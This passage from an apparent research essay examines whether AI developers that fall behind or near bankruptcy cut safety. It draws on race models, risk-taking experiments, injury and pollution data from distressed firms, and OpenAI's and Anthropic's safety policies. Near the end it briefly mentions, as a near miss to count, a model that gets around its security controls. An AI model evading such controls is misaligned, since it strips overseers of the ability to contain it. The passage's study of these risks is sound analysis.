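A developer's choice may also depend on whether it knows where it stands. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes a race more dangerous. For two firms with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formula gives no risk of disaster if neither firm knows even its own capability. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

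When firms know only their own capability, the weaker firm takes more risk. With an enmity of 1, each firm sets its safety at half its capability, so a firm with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety of 0.2, and one with 1.6 chooses 0.8. The stronger firm still wins, so the danger is high only if both are weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if a rival is just behind.

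In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found instead that hidden capabilities can make restraint harder. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The follower creates no risk as long as it stays behind.

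In the cooperative outcome, the follower advances at full speed and the leader decides whether to pause. If the leader pauses, the follower catches up, and both then advance no faster than safety knowledge. The leader will not wait if safety knowledge is too far behind, because during a long pause it would give up too much growth and remain exposed to the existing danger.

A firm that pauses alone may end up worse off, even when joint restraint would be better for both firms. In one example, safety knowledge improves at half the firms' top speed, and the leader faces a rival that never slows down. If the leader paces itself until the rival catches up and then races again, its expected profits are about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. If the rival were willing to slow down after catching up, the leader would do better by pacing itself.

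This cooperation depends on each firm noticing when the other cheats. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and a longer delay before release lets a firm build a larger secret lead before its rival can respond. When the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain restraint at all. When it is moderate, they can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough, and when it is high enough, they can do so however long the delay.

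The two results about information are compatible. The teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep choosing, so each can hold back in response to a rival's restraint. Publishing test scores that rank developers might therefore do harm unless developers can also see and respond to what their rivals do next.

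A company near failure is a poor candidate for such an arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms care less about future profits, and a company that may not exist next year has reason to care less about them. It could also cheat without being detected by using its new models only internally.

The assumption that only the leading model is dangerous probably makes developers who are behind look safer than they are. A developer with the second-best model can still remove its filters and sell it to anyone, and it may be capable enough for a criminal to use.

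### The value of second place

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition between labs. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months if a common rule set the same pace for all of them to maximise their joint payoff.

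The labs race for two main reasons. The first lab to arrive has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and each lab counts only part of the danger that its speed creates for the others. Gan compared a 75% risk of catastrophe under racing with a 6% risk under the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize while leaving the other motive in place closes 91% of that gap. If labs already took full account of the danger they create, removing the contest would close only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the risk under racing is 25% instead of 75%.

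These numbers come from an illustrative scenario. The 75% is one group's judgment, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, which largely guarantees that the contest plays an important role. The result about restraint by a single lab may be more useful. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 57%. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in the model either, because it sets no limit on speed.

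Gan's identical labs include no laggard, but the payoff formula also gives an answer for a lab that is ahead or behind. Let p be the lab's chance of winning a prize worth Π, and B the value of the business it keeps whether or not it wins. Through the contest, arriving a month earlier raises the lab's expected payoff by a fraction of about

κΠp(1 − p)/(Πp + B),

where κ, which Gan set at 0.075, is the strength of the contest. That fraction is also roughly the extra risk of catastrophe the lab would accept in return. The table compares a lab that keeps a business worth a third of the prize, as Gan assumed, with one that has nothing if it loses.

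| The lab's position against two level rivals | Chance of winning the prize | Gain from a month's speed if it keeps a business | Gain from a month's speed if it has nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 55% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| Level | 33% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| One year behind | 17% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

If a lab would still have a valuable business after losing the race, its incentive to hurry is strongest when the race is tied, and equally weak whether it is a year ahead or a year behind. A lab that would have nothing left after losing has more incentive to hurry the further behind it is. A laggard's prospects after losing may therefore affect its incentive to hurry more than its position in the race does.

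Most race models don't include bankruptcy, so they either leave out the difference between being behind and being near failure or fold it into a parameter such as enmity. They also tend to assume that a laggard can keep going as long as it likes, whereas a failing company has little time or money left to win.

Google's laboratory belongs in the third column of the table because it has a profitable parent even if it comes second. An independent developer with heavy debts is closer to the last column. The bankrupt Character.AI no longer built its own models, so it had no realistic way to win the race by taking more risk.

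## Experiments on people who are losing a race

The race models differ on whether laggards take more risk, and most assume that players can work out their best move. Experiments show what people do when they fall behind with real money at stake, usually a small amount. The experiment closest to AI development gives only weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, but stronger evidence that people copy a reckless rival.

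### A race with Safe and Unsafe moves

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move of 1 step and an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

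An Unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The player who had gone furthest won the main prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it, while the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

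Under these rules, a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who never makes one. In a nine-round race, that move brings only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum chance is 90%. But if the maximum is above about 13%, two players who always choose Safe earn more on average than two who always choose Unsafe.

A player who is certain to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe, because a setback affects only winners. That resembles the position of a failing company's owners, but it also means that a trailing player may choose Unsafe just for the extra points, with no hope of catching up. In the 90% group, players could earn more points by losing than by winning. If a rival plays Unsafe in all nine rounds, a player who does the same will tie and earn 6.8 points on average. A player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival will finish half a step behind but keep 16.6 points.

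### What the players did

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to be more careful under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. Its players took more risks, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as in the rules.

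The findings about race position come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. In one regression, which took account of each player's first move, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26%, with a p-value of 0.048. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. When the regression left out the first move, the effect was slightly smaller and the p-value was 0.113.

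Both estimates apply only when the two players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients of the first regression gives the effect in other situations:

| Moves in the previous round | Effect of one extra step of lead on the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both players Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
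| Both players Unsafe | 23% higher |

Players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were more likely to choose it again. Unsafe was the more common choice, so the lower half of the table probably covers most decisions. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development therefore describes only part of what the players did.

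The rival's last move predicted behaviour more reliably. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 84% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). Some of this effect may come from pairs who were more reckless throughout, rather than from copying. When Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the effect fell by more than half and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

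If players copy each other, the experiment is closer to Polborn's model, in which every developer matches the most reckless one, than to models in which the laggard takes more risk than the others.

### Why the winners took more risks

Winners of the race had generally played Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules practically guarantee this result. Both players take the same number of turns, and each Unsafe move is worth an extra half step, so the player with more Unsafe moves is always ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that falling behind encourages risk.

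Suppose after eight rounds Ann has played Unsafe six times and Ben twice. Ann has moved 11 steps and Ben 9. Ben now plays Unsafe because he is behind, while Ann plays Safe to protect her lead. If the race ends there, Ann wins by 12 steps to 10.5. The winner took more risks overall, six to Ben's three, even though both players responded to their positions as the theory predicts.

The same rule makes the effect of position hard to measure. Players fell behind only by being more cautious than their rivals, so comparing laggards with leaders partly means comparing cautious people with bold ones. That difference could hide a real effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their regressions do not show that one round's events cause the next round's choices.

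### Just behind and far behind

Weightlifting gives a cleaner test because athletes' ranks change within a single competition, often when a lift happens to fail. Each lifter makes three attempts at each of two lifts and announces the weight before each attempt. A heavier lift scores more but is more likely to fail. Only the best successful attempt at each lift counts, so a failure cannot reduce a score already achieved.

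Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Their strictest comparisons are between the same athlete's attempts at different ranks in the same competition. Lifters attempted heavier weights as their rank fell from first to sixth and then gradually lighter ones, and below seventeenth place they took no more risk than the leader.

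Athletes attempted at least 1.8 kg more when they were in sixth place than when they were in first, which is about half the usual increase between attempts. Simpler estimates of the difference range from 0.7 to 0.9 kg. Each extra kilogram reduced the chance of success by roughly one percentage point, so even the larger estimate implies only about two points more risk of failure.

The prizes help to explain the pattern. The largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth, where the lower-ranked lifter is one place short of a gold medal or of any medal. Lifters also attempted 1.2 kg more than usual when the athlete above them was close and the one below was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the reverse was true.

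This fits Stafford and colleagues' comparison to runners near the end of a race, where the runner slightly behind has the most reason to cut a corner. A weightlifter in twentieth place is unlikely to win a medal by adding two kilograms.

A laboratory experiment by Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, *Risk taking and investing in electoral competition*, found the opposite for people with a large disadvantage. Volunteers competed in pairs as politicians, and one in each pair paid more for each unit of campaign effort. One player chose between a high-risk and a low-risk campaign, then both decided how much effort to make. Weaker players chose high risk more often when their disadvantage was larger, while stronger players often chose low risk to protect their advantage. The researchers set the disadvantage in advance, so it could not have resulted from players' earlier caution.

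The two results probably differ because a gamble could achieve more in the election game, where luck could carry even a weak player past a single opponent. A lifter far down the ranking has to pass many others, and a heavier attempt adds only a little to the score. Competitors who are far behind therefore seem more likely to gamble when one success could put them back in contention. A developer with an inferior model may have no gamble that could do this, but one that mainly needs to impress investors may still have one.

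The leader can also respond by taking the same gamble. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, modelled two players who each choose between a safe and a risky strategy, then tested the model in a laboratory. They found that risk-taking depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two risky strategies tended to succeed together. Participants mostly behaved as the model predicted.

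Whether the leader should match a laggard's gamble depends on whether the two gambles would succeed or fail together. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead, and each side chooses between a safe project that adds 10 points and a risky one that adds anything from 0 to 20, with every value equally likely. If only the laggard takes the risky project, it wins a quarter of the time. If both take risky projects with unrelated results, the laggard wins 28% of the time, so the leader does slightly better by staying safe. But if the two risky projects always give the same result, the leader can guarantee a win by copying the laggard. Two AI companies using similar training methods could be in that situation, and then the laggard's gamble would give the leader a reason to gamble as well.

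Some people who are behind don't take extra risks. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017), in *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, studied professional football teams that met in two games, where chance decided which team had its advantage first. They tested whether a team that is behind after the first game takes more risks because it has nothing to lose, and found a negligible effect. In other laboratory tournaments, people who were far behind often reduced their effort. A company that gives up like this might neglect its safeguards through lack of interest rather than as a gamble.

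### From volunteers to a board

Participants in the AI race experiment spent about 20 minutes on it and received a fixed £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. None risked a career, a lawsuit or years of work. Their choices can show that a rival's behaviour affects people even when little is at stake, but not how strongly it would affect a board deciding whether to delay a model that cost billions of dollars.

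Small stakes probably don't explain the whole pattern, though, because elite weightlifters compete for medals, sponsorship and sometimes government jobs. Their coaches, who usually choose the weights, are also experienced and deciding on someone else's behalf, as directors do. But a coach who chooses too heavy a weight harms nobody outside the team.

Boards may also reason differently from volunteers. *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) found that participants took more risk when the tournament had fewer winners, but relied on simple rules of thumb instead of working out what their rivals would do. Copying the other player's last move is one such rule. Directors have advisers and weeks to think, so they should rely less on such rules. But they may have to decide quickly if a rival has just released a model and money is running out.

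### Testing ruin, limited liability and harm to others

The AI race experiment left out the two conditions that matter most for a failing developer. A setback cost players their own earnings but hurt nobody else, and no player could go bankrupt during the race. Researchers could add harm to others and the risk of bankruptcy separately.

The first change would be to choose at random which players start two steps behind a rival. Laggards would then be no more cautious by nature, on average, than leaders.

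To test whether the threat of bankruptcy makes players take more risks, the researchers could give players a balance that falls every round and remove anyone who runs out of money. Two players could then be equally far behind, one with enough money for ten more rounds and the other with enough for two. If the second took more risks, the cause would be the threat of bankruptcy rather than the position in the race. Later rounds would have to pay well, or players would have little reason to fear removal.

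An experiment on limited liability needs a loss that some players can pay in full and others cannot. Suppose a setback costs £10. Some players would hold £10 earned in an earlier task and could lose all of it. They need the money beforehand because researchers can't reasonably send volunteers home in debt. Other players would hold £2, and the researchers would cover the remaining £8. If Shavell's theory is right, the players with £2 should choose Unsafe more often.

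To study harm to third parties, the researchers could take the £10 from the pay of a bystander who takes no part in the race. They could then compare players who would lose the same amount themselves but whose setbacks would cost the bystander different amounts. The worked example of limited liability assumed that owners ignore harm to strangers. People might not, and this test would show how much such harm deters them from taking risks.

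Such a study would need many more players. The groups with maximum risks of 10% and 60% differed by about a third of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, researchers would need roughly 135 pairs in each group, if each pair counts as one observation. Fernández Domingos and Han had 172 pairs across all three groups. To learn about boards, researchers could also have teams of experienced managers make the decisions, with one member's pay depending on the company's survival and another's not.

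## What distressed firms in other industries did about safety

Economists have compared the finances of companies such as manufacturers, airlines and mining companies with their records of injuries, accidents, recalls and pollution. Most found that safety suffers when money is tight, but that alone doesn't show that the companies gambled. A company may keep using old equipment because it can't afford to replace it, or because it would rather risk an accident.

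Some safety measures cost money and others slow production, as two examples in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) show. A factory can replace the steel cable on its hoists with synthetic cable, which recoils less when it breaks but costs more. Alcoa, an aluminium producer, limited forklifts on one production floor to four miles an hour, which prevents collisions but slows the work. A factory short of cash has reason to keep the steel cable, while one with more orders than it can fill has reason to let the forklifts speed up. A company gambling on safety might do either, because it expects other people to bear much of the loss from an accident.

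### Less money, more injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw matched US government records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. The data covered 2,251 companies and about 25,000 workplaces, and the main comparison followed the same workplaces over time. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

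Debt predicted later injuries, but injuries did not predict later debt, so the injuries probably didn't cause the debt. Bad management could still have caused both. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed how much cash companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the United States let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injury rates fell at companies with foreign profits, compared with similar companies that had none.
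- When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, injury rates rose at companies that had a lot of debt to repay within a year.
- When oil prices rose, injury rates fell at the non-oil workplaces of companies that also produced oil.

A large increase in cash flow, of one standard deviation, would lower injury rates by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%. The credit freeze gives the weakest evidence, because injury rates at the two groups of companies were already moving differently before it. The oil comparison depends on only 19 oil-producing companies. But each event affected different companies, so one hidden difference between companies is unlikely to explain all three results.

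The tax holiday also helps to distinguish cutting safety for lack of money from gambling on it because there is little to lose. Only companies with foreign profits benefited, and most were presumably far from bankruptcy, so their owners already had plenty to lose. Their workplaces still became safer when the cash arrived. Cohn and Wardlaw also roughly estimated that each injury cost the company $99,000, through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other expenses. The companies therefore bore much of the harm, which makes it less likely that they cut safety because someone else would pay.

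Customers face a similar risk. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher likelihood of distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies with more debt falling due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls, which again suggests that lack of cash played a part. The recalls do not show whether managers could have paid for better quality control and chose not to. A company close to failure might also put off an expensive recall, so the figures could understate the faults at the most distressed companies.

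### Airlines near insolvency

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's accident rate with its profit margin the year before, so that the cost of an accident could not lower the profits used to predict it. Lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, particularly among the smaller airlines.

Earlier studies covering fewer years had found little connection, perhaps because accidents were so rare. The airlines in Rose's data had about three accidents per million departures between 1980 and 1986. She therefore also counted incidents, dangerous events that end without serious injury or major damage, which were almost 30 times as common. The results were similar, although careful airlines may report more of their incidents than careless ones do.

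An airline in financial trouble may have more accidents because it cannot afford maintenance and training, or because its owners have little left to lose. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study that comes closer to separating these explanations. Georges Dionne and colleagues found some evidence that debt raised the likelihood of accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth. The theory of limited liability predicts that owners will gamble at exactly that point, but insolvent airlines are also likely to be the shortest of cash, so the result fits both explanations.

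### More injuries in good times

If lack of money were the main cause of injuries, a boom should make workplaces safer. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, tested this in American metal mines from 1983 to 2015. World metal prices change for reasons outside any single mine's control. When the Soviet Union broke up, for example, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium abroad and the price fell.

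A higher metal price gives a mine more money for safety, but it also makes every hour lost to training or repairs more expensive. Charles and colleagues found that the second effect was stronger. They estimate that a 10% rise in the price of a mine's metal leads to about 1.5% more injuries per full-time worker, about 3.3% more hours worked, and about 1.3% more safety violations found by inspectors. New workers' inexperience explains only part of the rise in injuries, because injuries also rose among people who had been at the mine for more than six months.

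To find the effect of money alone, the researchers looked at companies that mined several metals. If the price of silver rises, a company can pass some of the extra cash to its gold mine, but it has no new reason to speed up work there. A 10% rise in the prices of metals from a company's other mines lowered a mine's injury rate by about 0.2%. That is much less than 1.5%, but a mine may receive only a small part of the extra cash, so the two figures don't show the effects of equal amounts of money.

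When the price of what they mined rose by 10%, the injury rate went up by about 0.7% at independent mines, compared with 1.6% at mines belonging to larger groups. Independent mines have no sister mines to help them through bad years, so they were probably shorter of cash, and the extra money did more to offset the added danger of working faster.

These results are consistent with those of Cohn and Wardlaw, who studied three events that changed companies' cash without making their products more valuable. The results also complicate the idea that failing companies are the most dangerous. When a mine's metal loses value, the mine comes closer to closing, but its operator also has less reason to rush, and on average its injury rate falls.

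### Just short of a target

The pressure to cut safety may be strongest when a small saving would make a visible difference. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An airline's likelihood of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% gap, in either direction, between its results and its profit goal.

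Charles and colleagues cite a similar finding by Caskey and Ozel. Publicly traded companies that only just met profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed or comfortably beat them. Managers seem to take more risk when a little extra effort could be enough to reach a target, as did the weightlifters one place short of a medal.

On this evidence, an AI developer that needs one more good quarter before a share sale may be more tempted to shorten its tests than one that has already missed every target. But an airline seldom closes because it missed a profit target. A developer that will close without new funding has far more at stake, so it may keep taking risks well after a healthier company would have accepted a bad year.

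### When debt went with better compliance

Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* found signs that debt can make companies more careful. The study covered 5,492 government safety inspections at 793 American plants between 1972 and 1987. Inspectors found fewer serious violations at more profitable companies, as most of the other research would suggest. But among companies with low profit margins, those with more debt had fewer serious violations, and this relationship weakened as profits rose.

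Researchers have suggested several reasons why a company in financial trouble might appear safer. Bankruptcy hurts managers, so they may try hard to avoid an expensive accident when their company is close to it. Lenders may also watch an indebted company more closely. Or the company may favour safety measures that outsiders can easily check, such as guards on machines, without becoming any safer overall.

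The link between debt and safety depends heavily on the method used to measure it. In Golbe and Filer's unadjusted results, more debt went with more violations. When they adjusted for each plant's usual tendency to break the rules, more debt went with fewer violations. Their method assumes that this tendency is unrelated to the owner's debt, but the reversal suggests that the two are connected. Cohn and Wardlaw avoided this assumption by comparing each workplace only with itself over time, and found more injuries when debt rose.

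The two studies also measured different things. Cohn and Wardlaw pointed out that a company short of money may make cuts that injure workers but break no rule. If so, both studies could be right, and an inspector could see improvement while more people got hurt. A struggling AI developer could similarly complete every test in its published policy while cutting the unscheduled work that might reveal an unexpected danger.

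But few of the companies were close to failure. Only slightly more than 3% of the inspections were at plants whose owners had operating losses.

### A court ruling that changed who pays

None of the evidence so far shows what happens when a company's owners become less responsible for harm but its finances stay the same. A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling created almost exactly that situation, and *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used it to study industrial pollution.

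Under the US Superfund law, companies responsible for a toxic site must pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may try to collect from its parent company. Before 1998, courts in some parts of the country made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere usually made them pay only if they had abused the legal separation between the two companies, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the tests that were stricter on parents.

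Parent companies in the stricter regions therefore gained protection that parents elsewhere already had. Akey and Appel compared how pollution changed in the two sets of regions, using 1994 to 2003 data on the plants of 6,953 parents. They controlled for differences between parents and between chemicals, so much of the comparison is between plants owned by the same parent in different regions.

In the five years after the ruling, toxic waste released into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants, relative to the others. The increase was about 17% at plants with publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which suggests that the ruling, rather than some other change in those regions, was the cause. The newly protected plants did not produce more goods, but they made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes.

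The ruling matters to a parent only if its subsidiary cannot pay for cleanup. A solvent subsidiary still has to pay, which reduces the value of the parent's stake. Consistent with this, Akey and Appel found that the increase came from subsidiaries with below-average records of paying their bills, while those with better records showed no increase. Not all of the weaker group were close to bankruptcy, since even the typical plant paid its suppliers two weeks late.

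The increase was also about three times as large when the parent was in the half of companies closer to distress, and it was concentrated at companies whose executives would earn more if the share price became more volatile, as the comparison between shares and options would predict. Akey and Appel urged caution about these results because the plants in the different regions were less alike within these smaller groups.

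This is the best evidence that companies deliberately take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. The ruling neither gave companies extra orders to fill nor took cash from them, so haste or a shortage of money cannot easily explain the overall increase. The increase fits Shavell's theory of companies that cannot pay for the harm they do. But most of the parents were not fighting for survival, and the savings on pollution control would hardly have rescued them if they had been.

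A shortage of money may still have strengthened the effect. Akey and Appel suggested that distressed companies moved money from pollution control to more urgent needs.

Parent companies may also have left their subsidiaries with less money. After the ruling, the share of subsidiaries with high-risk credit scores rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. A parent company that housed its AI laboratory in a subsidiary could also leave it with less money.

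### Whether distressed companies choose riskier projects

Saving on pollution control is a small gamble compared with staking a company on one product. The evidence is mixed on whether distressed companies choose riskier projects. Akey and Appel cite Eisdorfer (2008) among the studies that found signs that they do, and Gilje (2016) among those that did not. Gilje found that companies reduced their risks as they approached distress.

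Both can be right, because companies on either side of insolvency have opposite incentives. Suppose two companies must each repay $6 billion next month, and if a company can pay, its future is worth another $2 billion to its owners. Each can take a bet with equal chances of winning or losing $1 billion.

| | Has $6.5 billion | Has $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' position without the bet | $2.5 billion | Nothing |
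| If the bet wins | $3.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| If the bet loses | Nothing | Nothing |
| Average with the bet | $1.75 billion | $1.25 billion |

The first company should refuse the bet and the second should accept it. A researcher might well describe both as distressed, so the average result would depend on how many of each were in the sample. If lenders can demand their money back at short notice, a company may also have to become cautious well before its owners would choose to.

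A company can also reduce one kind of risk while increasing another. An indebted manufacturer might cancel a risky new product, which makes its profits steadier, but also put off replacing a worn valve, which makes an explosion more likely. An AI developer that dropped an expensive research project and released its next model half-tested would look more cautious to its bankers while putting the public in more danger. Evidence that distressed companies avoid risky investments is therefore only weak evidence that they keep their safeguards.

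### Sorting the results by cause

Distressed firms might neglect safety because they are short of money, in a hurry, or gambling. A good way to test for a shortage of money is to see what firms do when only their cash changes. A change in the value of their products tests for haste, and a change in who pays for harm tests for gambling. Few of the studies isolate one of these changes, so most of the results have more than one possible explanation.

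| Result | Most likely explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries rise with debt and fall when cash arrives (Cohn and Wardlaw) | Shortage of money | A gamble at the most indebted companies, which responded most to cash |
| Indebted companies have more recalls (Kini and colleagues) | Shortage of money | A gamble on weaker quality control |
| Less profitable airlines have more accidents (Rose) | Shortage of money | Bad management, which harms both profits and safety |
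| Injuries rise with the price of a mine's own metal (Charles and colleagues) | Haste | Less experienced workers, for part of the rise |
| Injuries fall when sister mines' prices rise (Charles and colleagues) | Shortage of money, now relieved | Safety managers moving from the busier mines |
| Airlines close to their profit goal have more accidents (BYU News) | Pressure to meet the goal, a form of haste | A small gamble |
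| Indebted, less profitable companies break fewer safety rules (Golbe and Filer) | Fear of bankruptcy, or closer monitoring by lenders | Spending only on what inspectors check |
| Pollution rises when parents gain protection (Akey and Appel) | A deliberate gamble | Shortage of money at distressed parents, for part of the rise |

Shortage of money has the broadest support as an explanation. The evidence that firms gambled deliberately comes mainly from one court ruling, with some from the insolvent airlines. The water polluters Ohlrogge studied increased their illegal discharges by half as bankruptcy approached. They may have been gambling or may have run out of money for treatment. Their increase was much larger than the 5% to 12% changes typical of companies under milder pressure, so studies of ordinary companies may be a poor guide to how companies behave in the last months before they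 fail.

### From mines and factories to AI developers

An AI developer's safeguards are more like the forklift speed limit than the synthetic cable, because their main drawback for the developer is probably delay. That makes the mining evidence especially relevant, but mines differ from AI developers in two important ways.

When the price of what a mine produces rises, the mine gets extra cash at once and spends some of it on safety. An AI developer with fast-growing sales may still be losing money because it has to pay for more computing power. It can therefore be short of cash and in a hurry at the same time, which is rarer for a mine.

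A mine also cannot raise the world price of copper by digging faster, so it has less reason to rush when the price drops. An AI developer with falling sales can hope to win customers back with its next model, so weak demand, which made mines safer on average, could make a lagging developer hurry more.

Workplace injuries are also much more common than the disasters AI safeguards are meant to prevent. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, companies had about four injuries a year for every 100 workers. A factory that cuts safety soon sees the resulting injuries and pays for many of them. A developer that cuts its tests for biological weapons risks may see only savings for years, and if a disaster happens, the damage may be far more than it could pay for. The temptation to cut safeguards against rare disasters is therefore probably stronger than we would infer from the injury figures.

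Because a healthy company has more to lose from such a disaster, the gap in safety between healthy and failing companies could also be wider for AI catastrophes than it was for factory injuries. But financially healthy companies can neglect safety too. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. BP was not close to bankruptcy, yet investigators blamed the explosion partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

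The factories, airlines and mines also had to follow safety rules, which were enforced with inspections and fines. These rules presumably limited how far a company could cut safety, whatever its finances. Where an AI developer's safeguards are voluntary, the same financial pressure could have a larger effect.

Researchers will struggle to measure that effect directly. Suppose ten developers operate for ten years, each in distress for half that time. If each developer has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, whether or not it is in distress, the expected number of disasters is 1. If distress doubles the chance, the expected number is 1.5. Nobody could tell from one or two disasters whether distress had doubled the chance.

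Rose dealt with the rarity of airline accidents partly by also counting dangerous incidents. AI researchers could likewise count near misses, such as a model that gets around its security controls but does no damage. They would face the same reporting problem, since a developer that looked hard for near misses and published them all could appear more dangerous than one that had stopped looking.

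## What AI companies' own policies and accounts reveal

AI developers have had too few disasters for a statistical study, so their own documents are some of the best evidence of what they might do under pressure. Safety frameworks are developers' published policies on which risks require which safeguards, or a delay. In several of them, developers also say what they may do if their rivals are less careful. Financial accounts show how close a developer is to running out of money, though few independent developers publish them.

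### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

In its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards that a model with those abilities needs. The April 2025 version has a clause about competitors, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to:

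- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably compared with the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of these conditions, and outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement.

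The condition about overall risk may not restrain a company much once a rival has acted. Suppose one poorly guarded model creates a 4% chance of a disaster, and each additional one adds half a percentage point, because criminals can already use the first. If four more developers released such models, each could truthfully call its added risk small, but together they would raise the chance to 6%.

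A laggard can use the clause more easily than a leader can, because it can often point to a rival's earlier release of a model with the same dangerous ability. But the clause doesn't let OpenAI relax its safeguards merely because it is losing customers or money. If its rivals were careful, OpenAI would have to break or rewrite the policy to relax them.

### When Anthropic would delay

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, and the promise did not depend on what its rivals did. It dropped this in version 3.0 of its policy. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

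| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
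| A competitor adopts a much better precaution, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

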